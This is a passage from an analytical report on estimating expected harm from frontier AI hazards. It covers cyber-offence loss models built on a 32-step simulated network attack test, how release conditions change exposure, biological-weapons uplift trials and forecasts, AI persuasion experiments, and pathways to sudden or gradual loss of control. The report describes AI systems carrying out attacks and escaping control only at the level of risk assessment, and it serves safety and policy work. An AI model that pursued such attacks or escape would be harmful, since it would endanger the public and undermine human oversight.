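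The breakdown by route has weaker support than the total. Anterola and colleagues say they chose the attempts, success rates and losses so that the ten routes would add up to $500bn. Their estimates include six successful attacks a year on critical infrastructure at $3bn each, and 1.2 national-scale compromises a year at $10bn each. Together these imply a loss of at least $3bn about every seven weeks, which is hard to reconcile with how rarely anyone reports a loss that large.

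### The 32-step network test

To estimate how far AI raises the chance of success, Anterola and colleagues use a test in which a model has to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. These are the results they collected:

| Model | Released | Average steps completed | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
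| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | about 11 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

GPT-4o had a tenth of the computing budget of the other models. Some results improved by up to 59% when the budget rose tenfold, with no sign of levelling off, so a result of "never finishes" applies only to the budget tested.

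Six successes in ten runs are also compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%, and in an earlier evaluation the same model succeeded three times in ten. The bigger problem is that a real company can be harder to attack than the test network. Every run starts from the same point of entry, whereas a real intruder first has to find one, and a real company may have staff who notice and respond. Anterola and colleagues accept that the test does not measure success in real crime, but they still use 60% as the success rate for attacks on companies.

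Anterola and colleagues also estimated the same quantity by multiplying the chances for each stage of an attack, taken from the companion study's small-company ransomware scenario, which gives 8.4%. The two estimates differ about sevenfold. Neither is clearly right, because the chances for each stage come from a different kind of attack and the test was run on an artificial network. Anterola and colleagues call the gap an open question and use the higher figure in their total.

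### One route by hand

The route for ransomware against large organisations shows what each assumption does. In the baseline, criminals make 50,000 attempts a year, half succeed, and each success costs $4m:

50,000 × 0.5 × $4m = $100bn

With a model as capable as Mythos Preview available to the public, Anterola and colleagues assume 10% more attempts, with a success rate of 60%:

5,000 × 0.6 × $4m = $12bn

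The increase in attempts is their own guess. The calculation also gives the benefit of AI only to the added attempts, so existing criminals succeed exactly as often as before. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Change | AI contribution per year |
|---|---|
| None | $12bn |
| Anchor of $100bn instead of $500bn | $2.4bn |
| Anchor of $1tn | $24bn |
| Success rate of 20%, as for GPT-5.5 on the test network | $4bn |
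| Success rate of 8.4%, from the chain of stages | $1.7bn |
| Existing criminals also succeed 60% of the time | $32bn |

The added harm is proportional to the anchor. With a $20bn anchor, the baseline has 10,000 attempts, so a 10% increase adds 1,000 attempts and $2.4bn in expected harm (1,000 × 0.6 × $4m). The last row uses the $100bn anchor and applies the higher success rate to all 55,000 attempts. This gives a total of $132bn (55,000 × 0.6 × $4m), which is $32bn above the baseline.

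Across all ten routes, AI adds $67.9bn a year. About 73% of it, $49.65bn, comes from high-volume crimes such as phishing, email fraud and ransomware against small companies. The 32-step test does not affect that part. A model that never finished the test would still add $49.9bn, and the remaining $18bn comes from the model completing the test in six of ten runs. The only measured AI capability in the calculation therefore accounts for about a quarter of the total. The rest comes from the authors' assumptions about attempts and success rates.

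The estimate leaves out defenders' use of AI, which could lower the total substantially. Anterola and colleagues think defensive AI is most mature against high-volume crime, since large email providers can filter messages by the billion, but they cite no measurement. The total would fall to $43.1bn if defensive AI cancelled half of the added harm from high-volume crime, and to $18.25bn if it cancelled all of it.

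### Release conditions and the 1.5% target

Anterola and colleagues then apply their exposure factor, which depends on how the model is released. The factor is 1 for public access and 2 for open weights. For trusted access, in which the company checks who its customers are, it also varies by type of attacker. It is 0.001 for low-skill criminals, who rarely pass the checks, and 0.09 for states, which can pose as legitimate customers.

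| Release condition | Anchor $100bn | Anchor $500bn | Anchor $1tn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | $27.2bn | $135.8bn | $271.6bn |
| Public access | $13.6bn | $67.9bn | $135.8bn |
| Public access with safety filters | $7.9bn | $39.3bn | $78.7bn |
| Trusted access | $0.06bn | $0.32bn | $0.63bn |
| Internal use only | under $0.01bn | under $0.01bn | under $0.01bn |

To keep yearly harm under $1bn, exposure has to fall to about 1.5% of public access ($1bn ÷ $67.9bn). The target is 7.4% with the lowest anchor and 0.74% with the highest.

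Each factor is the share of attackers who get access, multiplied by the share of the capability they can still use, the speed at which they can work and the chance that nobody detects them, plus an allowance for leaks. If these are 10%, 80%, 50% and 30%, and leaks add 0.3%, exposure is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.003 = 1.5%. If detection fails completely, exposure rises to 4.3%. No single control in this example comes close to meeting the target alone.

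Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they invented their factors too, and their conclusion about trusted access depends on them. Expected harm under trusted access stays below $1bn largely because they assume customer checks remove 99.9% of the exposure to low-skill criminals. If 3% of that exposure remained instead of 0.1%, expected harm would exceed $1bn at the central anchor. Companies could measure how often their checks fail, and outside auditors could verify the results.

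### A yearly total and a single-incident law

The $1bn threshold comes from California's law on frontier AI and applies to damage from a single incident. The $67.9bn is a yearly total of losses from mostly small crimes, such as account thefts that cost $10,000 each. In the model, only two of the ten routes have an average loss above $1bn: attacks on critical infrastructure and national-scale compromises. AI adds about 0.0026 successful attacks a year to these two routes, or one every 380 years.

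The model predicts almost no added risk from AI on the law's own terms, but 68 times the limit when harm is totalled over a year. Anterola and colleagues recognise the mismatch and treat $1bn only as an order of magnitude. That is defensible, but it makes the figure their own choice of how much added cybercrime to accept, about 0.2% of the current total. With a limit of $10bn a year, exposure could be ten times higher, at 15% of its level under public access. Safety filters alone would still not meet that limit, since they leave exposure at 58%.

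### What survives the objections

Anterola and colleagues claim that public access to a model like Mythos Preview adds more than $1bn of harm a year, whichever anchor is used. The result holds when they change one assumption at a time, but it can fail if several change together. With the lowest anchor, a success rate of 8.4% and defences that cancel all the added high-volume crime, AI adds only about $0.55bn. Other changes, such as AI helping existing criminals or letting attacks run at machine speed, would raise the estimate. The result is therefore likely, but less secure than the separate tests suggest.

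The gap between public and trusted access also remains, at least as a question to investigate. The order of the release conditions is unsurprising, since more access means more exposure. The calculation adds an estimate of how large the gap has to be and shows which measurements would determine whether a company has achieved it.

Anterola and colleagues also propose a minimum threshold that needs no dollar figures. A model would require stronger safeguards once its completion rate on the 32-step test, at a fixed computing budget, is distinguishable from zero. They use the lower end of a confidence interval to keep one lucky run from deciding the matter, but the lower end of their interval rises above zero as soon as a model completes the test once. Requiring two or three complete runs would fix this.

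The threshold would have treated the two models of April 2026 alike. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 as High and added safeguards, while Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold that applied to Mythos Preview, which finished the test three times as often as GPT-5.5.

Companies already act without a harm estimate. In August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in its Astra model. A model meets the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack from only a general goal. OpenAI based its conclusion on expert assessments and a few days of tests, then tightened its controls and paused the internal work that didn't meet them. An expert panel can take a month to assess a single scenario, which would have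 been too slow for this decision.

A capability threshold is therefore the better alarm, but it does not determine how tight the controls have to be. The exposure calculation helps with that. Suppose an audit finds that a company's customer checks and monitoring reduce exposure to 10% of what it would be with public access. For a model like Mythos Preview, the added harm would be $1.4bn a year with the lowest anchor and $13.6bn with the highest. Under a limit of $1bn, the company would have to tighten its controls in either case, without waiting for a better estimate of what cybercrime costs.

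## Estimating expected harm for biological weapons, persuasion and loss of control

Cybercrime already causes about $500bn of damage a year, and some victims report their losses, so the cyber estimate could start from those records. Nobody has comparable records for biological weapons, persuasion or loss of control. Assessors can still do parts of the same calculation for these three risks, but they run out of data at a different step for each.

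### How likely is a human-caused epidemic?

The largest survey on this question is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, from 2025. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records, how likely it was that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Participants then answered again under various assumptions about AI. These are the median expert's answers:

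| Assumption | Chance in the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row are private model weights, protection against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions), and a legal requirement that companies selling synthetic DNA check their customers and orders. Together they remove about 90% of the risk that AI added.

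The order of the answers is odd. A world in which half of all non-experts can make a live virus ought to be more dangerous than one in which a model does well on a test, yet the median expert gave the test the higher figure. Perhaps the experts took the score as a sign of a model that was good at much else. (A model had in fact matched the virologists by April 2025, years before most of the experts expected it.)

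Multiplying the chances by 100,000 deaths gives 300 expected deaths a year with no assumption about AI and 1,500 if AI matches the virologists. Both figures are minimums, because the calculation counts any epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people as 100,000 deaths, even if it kills ten million.

### From a test result to a number of deaths

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) also estimates severity, using a narrower scenario in which one person or a very small group deliberately starts an epidemic. Its model has six factors: the number of people with relevant training, the share who could make a virus, the share police or other defences would still stop, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does.

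He then assumed that AI enabled ten more in every hundred science graduates to make an influenza virus and helped produce attack plans that an expert panel judged satisfactory. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. The brackets show 90% ranges.

| | Without AI uplift | With AI uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
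| Chance per year, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Deaths per year, Righetti | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Deaths per year, reviewers | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

The British risk register assesses malicious risks over two years. Over that period, Righetti's estimated chance rises from 0.3% to 2%, which moves it up one likelihood band. He values the 12,000 extra deaths a year at about $100bn, or roughly $8m per death.

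The central figures are medians, but expected harm is a mean. Since the range with AI runs up to 305,000 deaths a year, a few very bad possibilities pull the mean far above the median. If the uncertainty is log-normal (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the mean is about four times the median, or nearly 60,000 deaths a year. Using the median of 14,000 in a ranking would therefore understate the expected harm implied by Righetti's ranges.

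The share of people who would try is the weakest of the six factors. There is hardly any evidence on it, and expected deaths are proportional to it. Righetti puts it at about three in 100 million for science graduates without AI and twice that with AI. The absence of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the risk, as Murray and colleagues point out, but the bound is loose. Fifty years without an event rule out a yearly chance above about 6%, with 95% confidence, and ruling out a chance above 1% would take about 300 such years.

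### The laboratory trial

Righetti's calculation starts from an uplift that someone would have to observe. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which has Righetti among its senior authors, reports a randomised trial that tested for this uplift. The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks to work alone on tasks that model the process of making a virus. Of these, 77 could use the best models of mid-2025 with their safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 had the ordinary internet.

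Four people in the AI group finished the three core tasks (5.2%), and five in the internet group did (6.6%). A difference of one person is weak evidence either way. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI may have cut the novices' chances to about a quarter or multiplied them by more than two and a half.

At the top of that interval, the success rate with AI would be about 17%, more than ten percentage points above the internet group's. Righetti's scenario involves an uplift of that size, although for graduates and a different virus. The trial is therefore weak evidence against his scenario, and it does not prove that AI gives no help. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%.

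Other results from the trial lean towards a small benefit. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Using a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

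The uplift looks much larger on computer-based tasks than in the laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised novices' accuracy on biology problems from about 5% to over 17%. An assessor who used this result would more than triple their estimate of novices' chances, while one who used the laboratory result would leave it roughly unchanged. Laboratory work is much closer to the hazard, but the laboratory result applies to models that are now more than a year old.

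### What the trial did to the forecasts

Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the result before it came out (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median prediction was a 27% success rate with AI, five times the real figure. Superforecasters came closest with 16%, and virologists were furthest off with 40%.

The forecasters also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1tn of damage. After they learned the result, which surprised most of them, the median fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 who answered a second time, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a later trial in which AI made novices five times as successful, the median rose only to 0.7%.

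Righetti estimates a sevenfold rise in risk from his uplift, while these forecasters estimate that the risk roughly doubles. Part of the gap comes from definitions. Parry and colleagues counted accidental releases as well as attacks, and a novice's new skills don't change the chance of a leak from a professional laboratory. Righetti's scenario also includes help with planning the attack.

The spread between forecasters is a bigger obstacle to ranking than any of these medians. The middle half of the first forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. With 100,000 deaths valued at $8m each, expected harm ranges from $40m to $8bn a year. The low end is far below Hazard C in the running example, and the high end is more than twice Hazard A.

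### Why biology has no minimum threshold

In July 2026 Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a minimum threshold for biology, as they had for cyber offence, and concluded that the evidence was too thin. In cyber they can check their estimates of attempts, success rates and losses against records of real attacks. In biology, they say, the rate of successful sophisticated attacks is effectively zero, nobody has observed one from beginning to end, and the death toll is hypothetical. Experts can refine their estimates, but they have no outcomes to check them against.

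They also looked for a test that could serve the same purpose as the 32-step network attack, but found none that was hard enough for current models, accepted outside the company that built it, and wide enough to cover the whole path from idea to harm. The nearest candidate is a set of trials that Anthropic runs with experts, which put the uplift at 1.82 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5, just under the company's signal of 2. Its next model seemed slightly less helpful. The samples were small and the results had no confidence intervals, so the differences between models could all be noise.

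They seem right not to name a threshold. A threshold triggers obligations, so two auditors who measure the same model should get the same answer. A ranking can use less precise estimates. Righetti's range is wide, but it is enough to conclude that biology should not rank near the bottom, and an assessor can use it for that purpose while acknowledging that it is untested.

### Persuasion: a precise effect and no price

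Researchers have measured persuasion directly and well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. Most of the researchers were at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) or the University of Oxford. In the experiments on attitudes, each participant rated a policy statement from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Conversations in the first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes. The shifts below are in percentage points, relative to a chat about an unrelated topic.

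| Human persuader | Shift | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They picked the topics, had paid time to prepare and earned more if they did well against the AI. The AI's main advantage was volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

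To turn this into expected harm, an assessor needs the number of conversations, the effect of each one, and the damage when persuasion works. Suppose a foreign government uses a model to talk to 500,000 voters, and 2% of them, or 10,000, switch to the candidate it prefers. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin moves by 20,000 votes. That changes the winner if the preferred candidate would otherwise have lost by 15,000 votes, but not if they would have lost by 300,000.

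The 2% is invented, not taken from the experiments, which measured agreement with a policy statement just after a conversation, among people who had agreed to take part in a study. Outside a study, a voter can close the window, forget the argument within a week, or talk to a chatbot arguing for the other side the next day.

Even with a reliable estimate of how many votes a model changed, someone would have to judge how harmful it is for the wrong candidate to win, and voters disagree about which candidate that is. In the experiments, the same persuasive skill that would help a swindler also raised money for children. The harm depends on who uses the model and for what, which no test of persuasiveness can measure.

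Marginal risk is easier to reason about. At 14 minutes each, 500,000 conversations would take human persuaders about 117,000 hours, or 65 years of full-time work, and would cost £3.5m at the debaters' hourly rate. A government could pay that, though it would struggle to find enough good debaters. A small extremist group could not afford it, so AI probably helps actors with little money the most.

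Fraud is the only persuasion harm with a clear monetary cost, because victims lose measurable amounts. But the cyber estimate already includes phishing and email fraud, and removing them from the persuasion estimate to avoid double counting leaves only harms that nobody has priced.

### Loss of control: no base rate

No AI system has yet permanently escaped human control, so we can't estimate the probability of this by counting past cases, as we can for house fires. Ziosi and colleagues name loss of control as a risk that is hard to measure because of this lack of historical data. They add that such a risk may involve several interacting scenarios rather than one dominant one, which makes it unclear what a single estimate would refer to.

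The Hugging Face breach and the other agent incidents of 2026 provide a little of the missing evidence. If companies also published how many hours their agents had run, reports of such incidents could show how often a chain of events leading to harm might begin. This rate corresponds to the number of attempts in the cyber formula.

The reports can't provide the next factor, the chance that an incident grows into something people can't reverse. Suppose companies report four serious incidents a year. If one such incident in a hundred would lead to a lasting loss of control, the yearly chance is about 4%. If one in a million would, it is 0.0004%. All four incidents would probably end well at either rate, so that outcome does little to show which rate is right. Companies also tighten their controls after an incident and then train more capable models, so next year's incidents won't be drawn from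 the same population as this year's.

### Drawing the path without the numbers

An assessor who lacks frequency data can still map the steps from a capability to a catastrophe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) does this for six risks, each with a hazard, an event and a consequence, and treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. In the sudden version, one superintelligent system acts against people and they cannot stop it. In the gradual version, many ordinary AI systems take over paid work until people can no longer afford what they need and lose influence over how society runs.

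Separating sudden from gradual loss of control is useful because the two call for different safeguards. Chin places the safeguards against sudden loss of control during development, for instance by halting work on a model that approaches dangerous levels of automated research. Such early safeguards would do little against gradual loss of control, since people want the useful systems that lead to it. The safeguards against gradual loss of control come later, and involve managing how AI enters the economy and protecting people's livelihoods.

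Chin says he doesn't assign probabilities or severities to any of the paths. He acknowledges that the sudden scenario comes from a work of fiction, and his historical comparisons are analogies. The Chilean coup of 1973 shows how fast a government can lose control to a coordinated opponent, and the stock market's Flash Crash of 2010 shows automated systems causing a collapse that nobody intended. Neither event helps estimate how often an AI would do the same. Murray and colleagues hope to extend their method to loss of control, but they exclude diffuse harms that cascade over time, such as labour market disruption, and most of the gradual path consists of such harms.

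### Measuring speed instead of harm

Anterola and colleagues don't try to estimate the harm from automated AI research, the use of AI to build better AI, because they consider it too unprecedented. But faster progress would worsen the other hazards, since it would leave defenders less time to prepare for each new model and could make models harder to understand. They therefore propose a threshold on the speed of AI progress, which a model crosses if it makes progress at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months.

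The number comes from the companies' own policies. OpenAI's threshold is progress at five times the 2024 rate for "several months", and Anthropic's is double the expected rate, which Anterola and colleagues read as lasting a year. If "several months" means three, both thresholds amount to one extra year's worth of progress, since (5 − 1) × ¼ and (2 − 1) × 1 both equal 1. Google DeepMind's wording, "substantially accelerating", is vague enough to be consistent with this.

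To measure speed they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score:

speed = (new model's score − earlier model's score) ÷ time between the two releases

Anterola and colleagues applied the threshold to Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 161. Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, scored 145. That is a gain of 43.6 points a year, 2.66 times the trend of 16.4 for Anthropic's models in 2024 and early 2025, and it did not cross the threshold. The decimals mean little, because Anthropic calculated the scores from its own selection of benchmarks and Anterola and colleagues read them off a chart.

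The rule can miss a full year of extra progress, as extending its own example shows. At 2.66 times the trend, Anthropic gained about 0.6 of a year's extra progress in those 134 days. Three more months at the same pace would bring the gain to a full year, the amount on which the rule is based, but the rule would never be triggered because 2.66 is less than 5. It would be better to add up the extra progress and act when it reaches a year, however long that takes.

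The measure also lags, because a new model's score reflects the help that earlier models gave in building it, and the new model's own effect appears only in its successor's score. Nor does the score distinguish a speed-up caused by AI from one caused by more computing power. Anterola and colleagues reply that faster progress is worrying whatever causes it. That is fair if the score is used as an alarm, but the cause matters when a company has to decide what to slow down.

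### How a blank becomes a low score

| Hazard | What assessors have | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons uplift | Forecasts, one laboratory trial, a full model with wide ranges | The number of people who would try, and the uplift from current models |
| Persuasion | Precise effects on individuals | Effects outside experiments, and a price for the outcome |
| Loss of control | A few incidents, diagrams of possible paths | The chance that an incident becomes irreversible |

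A spreadsheet of expected harm would list $68bn a year for cyber offence, based on the estimate for public access to Mythos Preview. It would list $100bn for biology if the assessor accepts an uplift that the trial didn't find. The cells for persuasion and loss of control would be empty. Sorting the column would put those cells at the bottom and adding it up would count them as zero, although nobody has judged these hazards to be small.

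People can make the same mistake without a spreadsheet, by treating missing evidence as a sign of low risk. "No significant difference" in a trial of 153 people becomes "no uplift" in a summary for ministers. A rule that hazards must be measurable helps to remove persuasion from a company's list. Literature reviews can mislead in the same way. Ziosi and colleagues warn that when their review lists few open problems for a topic, researchers understand the topic too poorly to say what its problems are, and that this doesn't make it less important.

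Putting a guess in the empty cell can cause the opposite error. A 1% annual chance of a $100tn loss gives an expected loss of $1tn a year, which puts the risk at the top of the ranking. Someone else could move it back down by choosing 0.01%, which gives $10bn. Nobody can check either guess, but both look the same in the table as a number from crime surveys.

It is better to fill the empty cell with the likelihood or cost at which the hazard would match one that has an estimate. Cyber offence, for example, has an estimate of $68bn a year. If a loss of control would cost $10tn, it would match cyber offence at a yearly chance of about 0.7%. If AI persuasion changed the result of one national election every ten years, each changed result would have to cost $680bn. A committee can debate whether 0.7% is too high, and its members will have to give reasons that others can examine. If they can't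 agree whether the chance is above or below 0.7%, they should rank loss of control level with cyber offence.

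## Scoring importance, tractability and neglectedness

Hazard B has the largest expected harm of the three invented hazards. ITN scoring instead estimates how much harm one more dollar spent on each hazard would prevent.

### The formula

Few people can guess that figure directly, so the formula splits it into three ratios that are easier to think about:

good done / extra dollar = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % more resources) × (% more resources / extra dollar)

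The three ratios are importance, tractability and neglectedness. Multiplying them cancels "% of problem solved", which is at the bottom of importance and the top of tractability, and "% more resources", which is at the bottom of tractability and the top of neglectedness. This version comes from *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice non-profit that calls importance "scale" and tractability "solvability".

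Take Hazard C. Its expected harm is $0.9bn a year, so solving one per cent of the problem averts $9m a year. Current spending is $20m, so one per cent more costs $200,000. With a tractability of 0.05, that $200,000 solves 0.05% of the problem and averts $450,000 of harm, which is $2.25 for each extra dollar. The same steps give the other two:

| | Expected harm per year | Cost of 1% more spending | Share of problem it solves | Harm averted | Harm averted per extra dollar |
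|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard C | $0.9bn | $0.2m | 0.05% | $0.45m | $2.25 |
| Hazard B | $9.6bn | $2m | 0.02% | $1.92m | $0.96 |
| Hazard A | $3.6bn | $20m | 0.1% | $3.6m | $0.18 |

ITN scoring ranks the hazards C, B, A, whereas the matrix ranked them A, C, B and expected harm ranked them B, A, C. Hazard C is the smallest risk, but so few people work on it that an extra dollar averts the most harm there. Although Hazard A is the most tractable of the three, an extra dollar spent on it averts only 18 cents of harm, so more of the same spending would cost society more than it saves.

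C's lead over B is uncertain because their ranges overlap. The likelihood ranges given earlier put C between $1.13 and $4.50 per dollar and B between $0.24 and $3.84, before allowing for any doubt about tractability. A's range, $0.12 to $0.27, is entirely below C's.

### The calculus version

Let *I* be the value of solving the whole problem, *r* the current spending, and *p*(*r*) the share of the problem that this spending solves. The value of one more dollar is the slope of the curve times the importance:

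marginal value = *I* × *p*′(*r*)

A one per cent increase in spending is 0.01*r* dollars, and it solves a share of 0.01*r* × *p*′(*r*). Tractability is the share solved per one per cent increase, so *T* = *r* × *p*′(*r*). Substituting gives:

marginal value = *I* × *T* / *r*

This holds for any smooth curve, provided the assessor measures *T* at the current level of spending. In practice, people estimate *T* without looking closely at spending, which works only if *T* stays roughly constant as spending grows. A constant *T* means logarithmic returns, so each doubling of resources solves the same share of the problem, about 0.69 × *T*.

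Under that assumption, doubling spending on Hazard C from $20m to $40m solves about 3.5% of the problem and averts $31m a year. That averages $1.56 per extra dollar, less than the $2.25 from the first extra dollar. When spending reaches about $47m, the return on another dollar for C falls to 96 cents, the same as B's current return.

If returns were linear, neglectedness would not matter. Suppose every $100,000 buys a backup system for one more hospital, and each system averts the same amount of harm. The thousandth system is then as good a purchase as the first, however much others have already spent. *T* rises in proportion to *r*, so the two cancel.

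### Where the framework came from

80,000 Hours credits the framework to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker that grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell and was formerly called Open Philanthropy. By 2014 both GiveWell and 80,000 Hours were informally comparing causes by scale, neglectedness and tractability, but it was unclear how to put a number on tractability.

*Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) estimates the value of an extra dollar of research, when nobody knows how hard the problem is, as *kB*/*z*. *B* is the benefit of having the solution a year sooner, *z* is all the money spent so far, and *k*/*z* is the chance that one more dollar brings the solution this year. *B*, *z* and *k* match importance, neglectedness and tractability. Cotton-Barratt had not set out to reproduce these three factors and took the match as some evidence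 for them. The evidence is modest because he assumed that each dollar's chance of success is inversely proportional to past spending, and neglectedness follows directly from that assumption.

He also gave tractability a meaning that people can estimate:

*k* = *p* / ln(*y*/*z*)

Here *p* is the chance of solving the problem by the time total spending reaches *y*. An assessor would get the tractabilities in the running example from this formula by expecting a 50% chance of solving Hazard A, a 25% chance for Hazard C and a 10% chance for Hazard B by the time total spending has grown 150-fold.

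If funding grows steadily, current yearly spending can replace *z* in the main formula. Cotton-Barratt applied this to nuclear fusion, using rough figures of $5bn a year in spending, $1,000bn a year in benefits, and a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reaches 100 times what it is now. The result is (1,000 / 5) × (0.5 / 4.6), or about $22 of benefit for every dollar spent.

In a 2016 talk, *Prospecting for Gold*, Cotton-Barratt brought these ideas to a wider audience. He suggested that a problem's importance and tractability stay the same as spending grows, and *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* shows that logarithmic progress follows from this. In February 2017, 80,000 Hours replaced its qualitative score for solvability with the percentage of the problem that doubling the resources would solve. Its current careers guide, *How to choose which world problem to focus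 on*, reduces the framework to three questions for readers who don't want the arithmetic.

### Why returns might be logarithmic

Suppose a field has ten problems that cost about $1m each to solve, ten that cost $10m and ten that cost $100m, and solving any of them does equal good. If researchers start with the cheapest, the first ten cost $10m in total, the next ten $100m and the last ten $1bn. Each batch costs ten times as much as the one before and does the same good, so returns are roughly logarithmic.

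Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, argues that this pattern is common wherever a field contains many unlike problems. He assumes that the problems' difficulties span several orders of magnitude, that the harder problems aren't much more valuable, and that no single discovery dwarfs the rest. He doesn't assume that researchers know which problems are easy. When he modelled people working on everything in parallel, returns still diminished, though more slowly in some cases. In one run with 100 problems, doubling the resources cut the return on an extra unit by a factor of 1.4, whereas a logarithmic curve would have halved it.

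The evidence for logarithmic returns is suggestive. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrived at a steady pace while the resources going into science grew exponentially, as logarithmic returns predict. New drug approvals in the United States show the same pattern, although Cotton-Barratt accepts that the loss of easy targets may not fully explain it. He also cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that found logarithmic returns in mature fields and square-root returns in new ones.

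That last finding matters for AI hazards because most work on them is recent. If two problems are identical except that one has a quarter of the funding, an extra dollar spent on that one achieves twice as much with square-root returns and four times as much with logarithmic returns. An assessor who assumes equal tractability for two young fields may therefore overstate the advantage of the less-funded one.

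### Scores on a logarithmic scale

80,000 Hours estimates annual spending at about $300bn on global health and under $100m on fighting factory farming, a ratio of more than 3,000. To cover such wide ranges, it scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two more points mean ten times as much. The assessor then adds the scores, which is equivalent to multiplying the factors in the formula, as in the repaired risk matrix.

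The anchors for money are simple. An importance score of 0 stands for $10m of benefit a year and a score of 6 for $10bn. A neglectedness score of 0 stands for $100bn of yearly spending and a score of 12 for $100,000 or less. A tractability score of 8 means that doubling the resources would solve the whole problem, and 4 means it would solve one per cent. The running example scores as follows, with the totals rounded after adding:

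| | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard C | 3.9 | 7.4 | 5.1 | 16.4 |
| Hazard B | 6.0 | 5.4 | 4.3 | 15.6 |
| Hazard A | 5.1 | 3.4 | 5.7 | 14.2 |

C scores 2.2 points higher than A, which corresponds to the ratio of $2.25 to $0.18, about 12.5. Only the differences between totals are meaningful here.

80,000 Hours considers a gap of four points or more, a hundredfold difference, reasonable grounds for confidence, and a gap of three or less closer to a toss-up. By that rule, all three hazards are too close to call. This caution is sensible because rounding alone can hide large differences. An assessor who picks the nearest row of the published scoring table gives Hazard A scores of 6, 4 and 6 and Hazard B scores of 6, 6 and 4. Both total 16, although an extra dollar does five times as much good on B.

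Like the British risk register, the scoring table sets exchange rates between different kinds of outcome. An importance score of 10 stands for $1tn a year of extra world output, 10 million years of healthy life, or a reduction of 0.01% in the risk of human extinction. That values a year of healthy life at $100,000. 80,000 Hours calls the trade-offs extremely uncertain and says they depend on judgements about future people and about animals. When a committee ranks an extinction scenario against ordinary cybercrime, this conversion affects the result more than anything else in the table.

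### Counting the same fact twice

Effective Altruism Concepts' *Importance, neglectedness, tractability* reports that Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours warned in 2016 that vague boundaries between the three questions led to double counting. For example, an expert might judge Hazard C very tractable because hardly anyone works on it and the easy gains are still available. That judgment already includes neglectedness. If the expert doubles C's tractability for this reason, from 0.05 to 0.1, the return rises from $2.25 to $4.50, although the expert has learned nothing new.

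In principle, the formal definition of tractability prevents experts from counting neglectedness twice. It measures the share of the problem that one per cent more resources would solve, and one per cent of a tiny budget is a tiny sum. Experts can also imagine that every hazard on the list had the same budget and then say which would be easiest to reduce. Both methods work only if experts follow the instructions, so an assessor should ask for their reasons and strike out any that mention how few others are working on the problem.

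### Whether neglectedness adds anything

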